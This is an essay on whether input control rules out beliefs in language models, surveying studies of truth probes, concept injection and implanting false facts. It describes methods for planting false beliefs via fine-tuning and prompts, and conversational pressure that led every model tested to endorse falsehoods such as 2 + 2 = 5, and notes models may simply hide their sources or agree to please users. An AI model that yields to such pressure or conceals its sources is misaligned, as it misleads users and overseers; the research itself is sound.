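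The defender's most attractive option may be to say that evidence, past and present, controls beliefs. That would fit the cases of the neighbours and the man who sees the dry roofs, and our opinion of the students who keep their false beliefs. It would not be trivial, because a person may have evidence for one thing and believe another. But the defender could then no longer explain belief in the way that Phillips explains perception, because what counts as evidence for rain depends on a person's other beliefs. The defender would again be using content to explain content, as with the text message, the telephone call and the nod that could each tell someone when a meeting is.

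## Whether control by input rules out beliefs in AI systems

Suppose someone gives a chatbot her appointments for tomorrow, asks when the meeting is, and gets the answer "at three". Does the chatbot believe that the meeting is at three? Some critics think it can't believe anything, because its input controls everything it produces, whereas human thought isn't controlled this way.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a *language model*, a program that continues text. The model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each possible next token is. After "Once upon a time there was a", it might give "fox" a probability of 40 per cent and "king" 35 per cent, and divide the rest among thousands of others. A random number then decides between them, and the chosen token joins the sequence for the next round. If x₁ … xₜ are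 the tokens so far, w stands for the numbers that training has set inside the model (its parameters) and rₜ is the random number, then the next token is

xₜ₊₁ = g(w, x₁ … xₜ, rₜ).

The argument against AI belief is short:

1. A model's input, together with random sampling, fixes its output.
2. Stimuli do not control human thought.
3. Therefore, a model does not think, and so has no beliefs.

The formula shows that the first premise is incomplete. Two models with different parameters can respond differently to the same prompt, just as the two neighbours drew different conclusions from the same wet street. And in a long answer, the model itself may have produced most of the tokens x₁ … xₜ.

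### Carchidi's argument

Vincent Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, starts from Chomsky's claim that ordinary speech is unbounded, free from stimulus control and yet appropriate. He argues that language models are stimulus-controlled because a model given an input will produce a likely continuation of it and, unless instructed otherwise, won't stay silent, change how it produces tokens or start a conversation. Engineers can make a model sometimes pick the second or third most likely token, but Carchidi thinks this leaves it just as controlled by stimuli.

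He grants that models can combine words in endlessly new ways. He also grants that chatbots give suitable answers, which companies train them to do using people's ratings. But he calls this suitability merely functional, because it serves a goal that someone has set and is caused by the input. He thinks a person's remark suits the situation without being caused by it.

A 2026 preprint, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, develops the argument by separating productivity from creativity. Productivity is the ability to build new structures from a system of rules, and creativity is using that ability without depending on identifiable stimuli. In one example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The preprint counts this as productivity because each run of the model was still a response to an input. It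 adds that this would be true even if the model could "know" that the disproof was right.

If control by input is compatible with knowledge, as that concession implies, it is also compatible with belief, because anyone who knows that a proof is right also believes that it is. The preprint therefore gives a reason to deny that models are creative in Chomsky's sense, but not to deny that they have beliefs. To conclude that they have none, a critic would have to add the premise that only free speakers can believe things. Jays don't speak, so this premise would also mean that a jay has no beliefs about where it hid its worms. Descartes might have accepted that, but many people would reject the premise instead.

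The preprint also argues that we can easily identify what controls a model, namely the prompt, whereas nobody can do this for human speech. But knowing that a model has received a prompt lets us predict only that it will answer, not what it will say. Chomsky objected to Skinner that we can't predict what a person will say about a painting. If we show a chatbot the painting and ask for a comment, we usually can't predict its remark either.

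An engineer can run a model twice with the same random numbers, changing one word of the prompt the second time, and see what difference it makes. Nobody can rerun a conversation with a person this way. This limits what experimenters can find out about people, but it does not show that human remarks have no controlling causes. The preprint itself allows that science might one day explain ordinary speech.

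Carchidi's notion of control is also broader than Stegmann's. If a model translates ten sentences, each sentence of the translation follows its own sentence in the prompt, much as tones follow pegs, so changing the fourth sentence of the prompt mostly changes only the fourth sentence of the translation. But if the prompt is "tell me a story" and the random number makes the hero a king instead of a fox, a palace may appear three paragraphs later. The parts of the story depend heavily on one another, like the pictures in the mind of the passenger with his eyes shut. The prompt is still one of the causes, but the series is much closer to internal ordering.

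### The 2026 reply

In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which encourages linguists to use language models, together with 25 commentaries. One of these, *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect* (2026), appeared online in July and draws the opposite conclusion from Carchidi's. Chomsky had suggested that creative language use might always remain a mystery. The commentary calls language models the "first viable scientific models" of it, because they produce fluent language that suits the situation and offer concrete hypotheses about how this happens.

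The disagreement depends partly on what "free from stimulus control" means. No language model can meet the condition if it means that nothing in the situation causes the remark, but a model may well meet it if it means only that we can't predict the remark from the situation. On the second reading, models show that a mechanism can produce speech that is unbounded, appropriate and hard to predict. A follower of Descartes could say that the model only looks free. But Descartes proposed to detect minds by observing how they use words, and we can't tell by such observation whether a person's remarks are uncaused or have causes that nobody can trace.

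Other commentaries differ about how much language models explain. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call them "useless for linguistics". Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, considers them good tools but thinks calling them cognitive models overstates the case. By contrast, *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) treats its title claim as a starting point for new research.

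Even if the July commentary is right, it doesn't follow that a model believes anything. A computer model of a storm can help explain storms but produces no rain, whereas a computer that simulates addition really does add. Whether a good enough model of a speaker would have beliefs depends on whether simulating belief, like simulating addition, is enough to produce the real thing.

### What the parity reply establishes

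A more direct response, the *parity reply*, rejects the argument's second premise. If outside things control human beliefs too, such control can't rule out beliefs in a machine.

One human thought under extrinsic control is enough to show that such control is compatible with thought, and Nes describes several, such as the radio announcer's judgments about Silva. The reply therefore doesn't need to claim that all human beliefs are under extrinsic control.

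Historical control also has a counterpart in machines. In the first stage of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's predictions with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. If the training texts had consistently given Lyon as the capital of France, the model would now answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital. A message determines what its reader believes about a meeting in much the same way.

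Critics can answer that the announcer can also think about Silva when she isn't watching him. On this view, a model lacks organismic control because it does nothing until a prompt arrives. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) compares systems that wait for prompts to hibernating animals, whose agency is temporarily dormant. Similarly, a woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although she can't call the belief to mind. The parameters that lead a model to answer "Paris" also persist between prompts. So the need for a prompt is at most a reason to deny that a model thinks on its own initiative, not that it has lasting beliefs.

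The chatbot can lose track of tomorrow's meeting more easily. If someone deletes the appointments from the text the model is processing, and they aren't saved elsewhere, it can no longer answer the question. The chatbot's state therefore depends on present input, just as the belief about Omaha depends on Beck's helmet. But Beck still counts the helmet wearer's state as a belief, so this dependence doesn't prevent the chatbot's state from being one too.

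*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues from parity with humans that explaining a model's behaviour by its mechanism doesn't by itself show that it has no beliefs. Sceptics often say that a model is "just" multiplying tables of numbers or predicting the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it does. But we can explain a person's behaviour by the activity of her neurons, and most people don't conclude that she has no beliefs. The sceptic must either apply the same reasoning to humans or say why the two kinds of explanation compete only in machines. Predicting the next token can also involve reasoning. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem, even if a model could also get it right from memory.

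None of this is a positive reason to think that machines have beliefs. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. Each temperature causes a matching position of the strip, so the series of positions is under external control. The strip also has the function of following the temperature, since a strip that sticks has failed. If control and a function were enough for belief, the thermostat would believe that the room was cold. The parity reply shows that a controlled state can be a belief, but some controlled states, like the position of the strip, are not beliefs.

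### When beliefs explain what a system does

List would credit a system with beliefs and choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than an explanation without them. A mechanical explanation of the thermostat works well and is simpler. He says much the same about a chess computer that follows a fixed rule for selecting the move with the highest score. But we can hardly explain why people vote or keep appointments without mentioning what they believe and want. List thinks the same may be true of a machine so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice.

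Complexity isn't enough for a system to have beliefs, since the weather is complex too and attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us forecast rain. Attributing beliefs has to help us explain and predict what the system does. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her meeting has moved to four. The chatbot then recommends a later train, changes her reminder and corrects an email to her colleague. A single belief about the time of the meeting would explain all three actions, and would lead us to expect the chatbot to reschedule her taxi too.

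For List, such success is evidence of a real state inside the system. He contrasts this with Daniel Dennett's view that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs to it. But if success is only evidence, we still need to know what the state is and what makes it about the meeting.

Grzankowski and colleagues define an *F-belief*, named after Jerry Fodor, as an internal state that has a certain content and plays the causal role of a belief. It may lack much that human beliefs have, such as links with emotion. They suggest as a working hypothesis that language models sometimes have such states. The proposal is modest and reasonable, but they don't explain what gives these states their content.

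Critics have a better argument from control when trivial changes in the wording of a question change a model's answer, because it is then hard to credit the model with a stable belief on the matter. Control by training can also be too strong. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon who can't operate on the injured boy explains, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died, because the familiar riddle outweighed the wording they were given.

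Such failures are evidence against particular beliefs, but people make similar mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude that they had no belief about Noah. How strongly a failure counts against a belief depends on how often the system fails and whether another explanation is more plausible than the absence of the belief.

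### Designed functions and trained functions

If functions help to determine content, it matters where a machine's functions come from. The thermostat's functions come from its designers, who chose the strip because it bends with temperature. A language model's engineers choose a goal, such as predicting the next token, and a procedure for adjusting the parameters. But they don't decide which internal state should stand for Paris or three o'clock, and often don't know which one does.

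This makes training look more like the learning that, on Dretske's account, gave state C a function in the girl on the dairy farm. Training may likewise have linked some of a model's internal states to certain outputs because of what those states indicated. Such states would have functions that no engineer assigned, and they could fail to perform those functions.

But it is hard to say what a model's internal states would have the function of indicating. The girl's reward was milk, which comes from cows, whereas a model in the first stage of training succeeds by matching text. Suppose that every text about a certain mountain gives its height as 3,000 metres, but it is really 2,900. A model that outputs "3,000" has done what its training rewarded. If its state has the function of indicating what is written about the mountain, the state is working perfectly and nothing is false. A person who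 read the same texts would have a false belief about the mountain, not a true belief about the texts.

List cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate beliefs about the world could help a model predict text. Writers usually describe mountains, trains and meetings accurately, so a model that represents these things may predict better than one that has only memorized phrases. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether models have such beliefs as largely an empirical question. Their argument is a good one, but training reinforces a state for tracking a mountain only as far as the texts themselves track it. Dretske's account of the girl faces the same kind of difficulty.

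Later training can affect what functions a model's states have. If a program runs the model's code and rewards the model only when the code works, a state can be useful because it tracks what the code does rather than what people write about it. If the model is rewarded for high ratings from people, a state may instead acquire the function of tracking what they like. A model trained in all these ways could contain states with several kinds of function, and the state behind "the meeting is at three" might have any of them.

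### Text and the things it is about

For a model that receives only text, the counterpart of light on the retina is a string of numbers that stand for tokens. This input depends on what the user types, which depends on her beliefs, which depend on the message about the meeting. The model's state might represent any of these.

People also have beliefs about many things they have only read about, as Chomsky did about Moscow from newspapers and maps. So learning about a city through other people's beliefs doesn't by itself prevent a model's states from being about that city. But Chomsky already knew streets and rivers by sight, which helped him understand what he read, and a model trained only on text has no such experience to draw on. Models that also receive images have more than text to draw on, but an image is another stimulus, so we can ask again whether the model's state is about the picture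 or the street.

Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and Putnam concluded that the trail doesn't by itself represent him. A language model's sentences about Churchill do depend on him, because the model learned from what people wrote about him. If he had never become prime minister, those texts and the model's answers would have been different. But a printed encyclopedia depends on Churchill in the same way and has no beliefs about him. So this dependence may explain why the model's words are about Churchill, but it doesn't show that the model has a belief about him.

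Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models produce text without communicative intent, partly because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might have to represent what people think to predict their words or earn their approval. They also doubt that we know enough about minds to say what kinds of history a mind must have. Their reply leaves open the possibility that models have beliefs, but anyone who thinks that a state gets its content from its history still has to say which part of a model's training provided that content.

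### Original and derived intentionality

The encyclopedia illustrates a distinction that John Searle made important in this debate. A state has *original* intentionality, which Searle usually called intrinsic, if it is about something without anyone having to interpret it. A thing has *derived* intentionality if it is about something because of how people use or interpret it. If everyone forgot how to read English, nobody could learn about a meeting from the marks "meeting at three", but the woman lying in bed could still believe that her meeting was at three.

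Searle thought that computers have only derived intentionality. In his best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside take his output for a Chinese speaker's replies, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics answer that the whole system of man, rules and symbols would understand Chinese, even though the man doesn't.

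The parity reply doesn't answer this argument, because Searle's objection isn't that outside symbols control the man. He accepted that the brain is a machine, and thought that brains produce original intentionality through their biological powers.

Dennett objected that human intentionality is derived too. Natural selection gave our ancestors' states their functions, so on his view we owe our meanings to evolution as a machine owes its meanings to engineers. But content can depend on how people interpret it or only on how it originated. A word depends on people to give it a meaning. A woman wouldn't have the concept of a meeting without the people who taught it to her, but her thoughts can be about meetings without those people continuing to interpret them.

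Trained functions are a better candidate for original intentionality than designed ones, provided that functions can supply content at all, which Searle denied. If a state in a chatbot were about meetings only because an engineer had labelled it "meeting", its content would be derived. If training gave the state its function, mislabelling the state wouldn't change that function. People set the goal of the training, but that doesn't settle whether the content is derived. Dog breeders have selected pointers for their skill in finding birds, but a pointer that smells a partridge doesn't need the breeder to make its perception about a partridge.

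### Agents that work on their own text

The claim that models only react to prompts is harder to apply to *agents*, which use a language model and tools to carry out tasks. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, repeatedly gathers information, acts and checks the result. By 2026 agents could work this way for hours after a single request.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an app shows the wrong meeting times. The agent reads the code and writes "the error is probably in the date format". It runs a test that rules this out, so it writes "the date format is fine, check the time zone" and looks there. An hour later it fixes the time zone. The request started the work but did not determine these steps. Some depended on the test results, which came from outside the model, and others on the agent's own notes.

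*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* argues that an agent's actions are functions of its inputs, even when the two are far apart in time. It applies this argument to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents produced over 120,000 posts within days, some about forming unions or founding a religion. But people had registered the agents and directed them to take part, and a timer regularly prompted them to return to the site. The preprint also argues that a random starting signal would not make an agent creative, because creative actions must be appropriate as well as independent of stimuli.

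This fairly describes how the activity starts. But what starts a series need not control its order, as with the button of the electric bell. A human programmer might also begin work because her manager asked her to, and we would still say she thought about the problem.

It is less clear whether the agent's notes are stimuli or thoughts. They reach the model as tokens, just as the programmer's request does. If someone secretly changed "time zone" to "screen size" in the notes, the agent would probably check the screen. This suggests that the notes are stimuli, but changing a person's memory would also redirect her, and that doesn't make her memory a stimulus.

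When someone does a long sum on paper, a digit she carries produces a proximal stimulus as light from it reaches her eyes, but writing it down and reading it back are also steps in her calculation. Whether an AI agent's notes count as input also depends on which system we mean. The model maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, so every earlier token is input to it. But the notes are closer to working memory for the agent, which consists of the model, its notes and its tools. A critic is right that input controls the model, but it doesn't follow that input from outside controls the agent.

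Internal ordering alone does not make the notes thoughts, since a program that counts upwards from one also works on its own last output. The agent's notes are better candidates because the agent gives up its first guess when the test counts against it, and its second guess guides several different actions. Helton and the F-belief account give beliefs roughly this role. But a note may be a poor record of the states that guide the agent, so we can't determine its beliefs from the notes alone.

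The agent also comes closer to organismic control than a single answer does. While looking at the time zone, it may use a fact from its training that neither the request nor its notes mention, such as the date a country abolished summer time. It still needs a person or a timer to start it, whereas the woman in bed can begin to think about her meeting unprompted. This difference in initiative would be a difference in belief only if believing required the ability to start thinking by oneself.

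### Belief, consciousness and moral status

A machine might have beliefs without being *conscious*, that is, without there being anything it is like to be that machine. List treats agency and consciousness as separate in principle, and Grzankowski and colleagues think that attributing consciousness to a model requires much more caution than attributing beliefs to it. Searle disagreed, holding that a state has original intentionality only if it could become conscious. Some other philosophers hold that all content ultimately depends on conscious experience. On either view, a machine that could never be conscious would have no beliefs of its own. Whether a machine has *moral status*, which means that it matters morally for its own sake, is a further question. Many philosophers tie moral status to the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, so belief alone would not confer it. Others think that an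 agent with desires might have some claim on us even if it felt nothing.

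## Experiments on what controls the internal states of language models

Experiments can help us find out whether a chatbot that answers "at three" has a lasting state behind its answer, which we can't learn from arguments about control. Unlike a psychologist studying a person, a researcher studying a language model can read every number it computes, change some of those numbers and run the same prompt again.

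A language model's prompt corresponds to a present stimulus, and its training texts to past ones. Changing only the prompt therefore tests momentary control, and changing only the training tests historical control. An experimenter can also keep both fixed and alter the model's internal states directly to find out what those states do.

### What would count as a belief in a model

We can often discover what a person believes by offering her a bet. If she would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, she probably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a way of marking sentences as true or false. They set four requirements, which a model can meet to a greater or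 lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know, such as which country Paris is in.
- *Coherence*: a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of mark works for cities, numbers and plants.
- *Use*: the marks help determine what the model writes, as a person's beliefs help determine what she does.

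Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, though they accept that a model trained only on false texts might have reasonable but false beliefs. They start with true beliefs because one reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well. They also say that uniformity is a practical requirement. A model could track truth differently for each topic, and researchers would then have trouble finding its beliefs. Failing the test of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the test of use.

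The four requirements apply to a model at a single point in time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs have to be during a conversation. Several of the later experiments measure how stable they are.

### Reading a state and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of stages called *layers*. At each layer it represents each token by a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that predicts something from these numbers. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to sort the two groups using only those activations. Then they test it on new sentences. If each sentence had only two activations, we could draw it as a dot, and training would find the line that best separates the dots for true sentences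 from the dots for false ones.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were very accurate on their own test sentences, none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

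More varied sentences would reduce the problem but not remove it, because researchers have to use statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and most of those are also easy to check online and widely believed. Chomsky similarly objected to Skinner that two terms can differ in meaning even if they apply to the same animals. Even if a probe sorts every test sentence correctly, we may still not know whether the model's state represents a sentence as true or as something most people say.

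A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Activations can carry information that has no effect on what the model writes, just as the pitch of an engine can indicate a car's speed without affecting it.

Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to test for use. They first find the direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones. They ask the model whether "Paris is in France" is true and record its answer. Then they run the same prompt again while pushing the activations towards the false side. If these interventions systematically make the model's answers worse, the model was probably using that state to keep track of truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used this method in 2023 and also found that the direction of truth could differ between positive and negative sentences about cities, which counts somewhat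 against both coherence and uniformity.

It is easier to test whether a model uses a representation of grammar than whether it uses a belief. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed result, because what the model writes also depends on its aims. A model that aims to deceive does better with true beliefs, as an honest model does, but writes something quite different. The behaviourists had the same trouble with the sentence "The telephone is out of order", because listeners who believe it can act on it in many ways.

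### Facts from training and facts from the prompt

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared historical and momentary control by giving Llama 3.3 70B the same false facts in different ways. There were 24 false facts, usually given one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

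The researchers tried three methods. In the first, they put the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. In the second, they edited the model's parameters directly to replace one association with another. In the third, *fine-tuning*, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

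One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model would use it without a reminder, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both prompting and fine-tuning usually led the model to rely on the false fact in such tasks, unless the fact was too absurd, but direct editing mostly failed.

Prompted and fine-tuned models differed when the researchers challenged them. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The fine-tuned model's answers changed only slightly, but the prompted model's changed a good deal. In another test, a second model argued against the false claim over four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept to the claim and often argued back, while the prompted models often gave it up. In a separate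 test on six facts, making a fine-tuned model reason for longer hardly affected its answers.

This is good evidence that training can give a model states that outlast and resist a prompt. The fine-tuned model resembles the students who still thought well of themselves after learning that their test scores were fake, although nobody has given people and models the same test. But the second model was arguing for the truth, so a fine-tuned model that resisted it scored well on stability by failing to respond to good reasons. On Helton's view, a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it in response to such reasons.

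The results for the least plausible facts show that the number of invented documents doesn't fully determine a model's answers. The model taught the inverse cube law was trained on as many invented documents as the other models. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Presumably, what it had already learned about physics weakened the documents' effect. That knowledge also came from training, so the result doesn't refute historical control, but the invented documents alone can't explain the model's answers.

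Slocum and colleagues also trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the false facts. For all but the most absurd facts, the probes tended to classify the false version as true and the real one as false, whether the false version came from fine-tuning or from a prompt. So these probes couldn't distinguish a state that would survive a debate from one that would not.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes caught most of them but missed the most plausible of those implanted by fine-tuning. A probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieves the fact. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of those words.

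### Training a model to accept its prompt

Training can change what a prompt does, so the contrast between prompting and training is not fixed. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they put the relevant fact in a marked slot in the prompt. They then filled the slot with facts that had not appeared in training.

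A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the slot as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The original model scored low partly because it often did not act on the fact, and partly because responses that cited the prompt did not count. In a related test, it acted on the fact in 30 per cent of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent. Citing a source is not evidence of disbelief, since a person who says "according to the message, the meeting is at three" may well believe it. Sutradhar and Roger use the stricter measure because a model that cites the prompt may only be playing along.

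The experiment combines historical and momentary control. Training gave the slot its control over the model's answers, much as Skinner thought past stimuli give present stimuli their control over behavior. The fact currently in the slot determines which answer the model gives. The resulting states are less stable than those from fine-tuning on a single fact. The model was more likely to change its answer if a user insisted twice that reliable sources said the opposite.

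Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the slot, which raised its scores on several tests. But they acknowledge that this may only have taught it to stop mentioning the slot. Their new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. They suspect that more capable models will notice more conflicts with what they already know, so the figure of 0.86 may not apply to them.

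### Talking a model out of arithmetic

Conversation may lead a model to deny even facts that appear throughout its training. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for *core beliefs*, which many other beliefs depend on and which people therefore tend to protect. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They tried to get each model to stop rejecting five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

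In some of their challenges, the user told the model that it had only absorbed data and had no real knowledge. In others, the user appealed to friendship and trust, exploited something the model had conceded earlier, or criticized its way of arguing. None of the challenges offered evidence about the Earth or arithmetic. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgment. They ran every test five times, each time in a new conversation.

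Every model tested gave in to at least one approach. The models from 2025 typically gave in after three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough for all of them. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but gave in to sceptical arguments or to criticism of how they argued.

This shows that a prompt can override what a model learned in training, but not how often it does. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as failing if it failed in even one of five runs, whether it endorsed the falsehood or only suspended judgment, and they had refined their challenges until they worked. They were searching for any conversation that would make a model give up a correct answer, while Slocum and colleagues measured how often a model held out against ordinary arguments. This difference helps explain why a model could be talked out of 2 +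 2 = 4 in one study but could keep a false baking temperature through a debate in the other.

A model may also say that the Earth is flat without having changed any belief about it. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that failing at a task doesn't always mean lacking the underlying competence. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. Training a model to please users might likewise make it agree with them whatever its internal states represent. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical or accommodating, but they couldn't exclude answers in which the model pretended without saying so. They suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the fact changes when it gives in.

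Even if the answers reflect changes of belief, the study counts only against core beliefs, since people readily give up a belief about where a friend lives when they hear that she has moved.

Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, but they predict that people would say "I can't answer your argument, but the Earth is still round" more often than models do. They note that no model responded this way when it gave in, but this is partly true by definition, because a model that did so would not have counted as giving in.

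The number of turns and the most effective challenges will probably soon be out of date, since both changed within four months. A more lasting question is whether newer models also resist kinds of pressure their training didn't cover.

### Changing a state without changing the prompt

In *concept injection*, researchers change a model's activations while it processes a prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses this method to test whether models can report on their own states. In one example, Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 as it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a comparison text to get a pattern for "all caps". He told the model that he might insert a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations. The model reported an unexpected thought related to loudness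 or shouting, but reported none when he didn't add a pattern.

The model reported the thought before the pattern had visibly affected what it wrote. This matters because, if it had first written a page in capitals, it could have worked out what had happened by reading its own text. But Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even when the pattern was in a suitable layer and at a suitable strength.

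In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also added a pattern for bread to the activations from just before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the change in the activations must explain the different replies.

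These experiments show that internal states affect a model's answers, but not that the model controls those states, because the experimenter inserted them. A further experiment comes closer to organismic control. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than when he told them *not* to think about aquariums, though the match was above its usual level in both cases. The models were representing something that the sentence didn't mention, but the prompt had told them what to represent. They resembled a passenger who pictures traffic lights because the driver asked him to, rather than one who does so unprompted.

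Later work suggests that noticing a state and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large models with public parameters. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but often named the wrong concept, typically a common, concrete one such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. The ability was strongest when models played the assistant role they had learned in later training.

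The 20 per cent figure is therefore likely to become outdated. Anthropic first published it in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters could learn to identify injected concepts, including some that were not in its training. A low rate also isn't evidence that a model lacks beliefs, since a jay may believe that there are worms under the sand without being able to report any of its own states.

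### Words that a model represents but doesn't write

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to find words that a model is ready to use but may never write. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's output. Let hₗ,ₜ be the activations at layer l for the token in position t, and let h_final,ₜ′ be those at the last layer for the same token or a later one. For each layer, the researchers calculated

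Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,ₜ′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ

over many positions in a thousand texts. The derivative says how much each final activation would change if an earlier one changed slightly. Multiplying a set of activations by Jₗ, and converting the result into scores for tokens, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out a general readiness to say a word, and not an effect peculiar to one text.

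In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts".

Like a probe's output, the lens's output doesn't establish whether the model uses the representations, so the researchers intervened to test this. They could swap the strengths of two words in the activations, leave everything else alone and see what the model did. They also suppressed the whole class of representations that the lens picks out. The model still wrote fluently and could interpret its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. These representations therefore seem to contribute to the model's reasoning.

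In a further experiment, researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in similar situations even when nobody interrupted. The lens showed words such as "honest" in those situations, and removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement. Historical control thus worked through internal states that the researchers could identify and remove.

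A word in the lens is still not a belief, because the list of words alone doesn't show how the model has combined them. For example, "meeting" and "three" might both appear while a model works out that the meeting is *not* at three. The basic lens also finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

The researchers compare these representations with the *global workspace*, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The study did not test people, so the comparison is only with a theory of the human mind. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that travel back and forth between regions, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token.

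Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to check whether their model internally treated the facts in the slot as false, by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its middle layers. A false fact in the slot produced a strong signal in the original model, but in the trained model the signal was about as weak as for a true fact. This suggests that the trained model had come to represent the fact as true. However, the lens measures a readiness to say "false", and training might have reduced only that readiness.

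The result for the original model also seems to conflict with the earlier probe results. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes usually classified a false fact in a prompt as true, whereas the lens results suggested that a model can represent such a fact as false. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so both results may be right. If so, one measure is not enough to establish what a model believes. A better test would be to alter the state that supposedly represents cakes as baking at 450°F and see whether the model changes its recipes, its oven code and its estimate of the bakery's budget.
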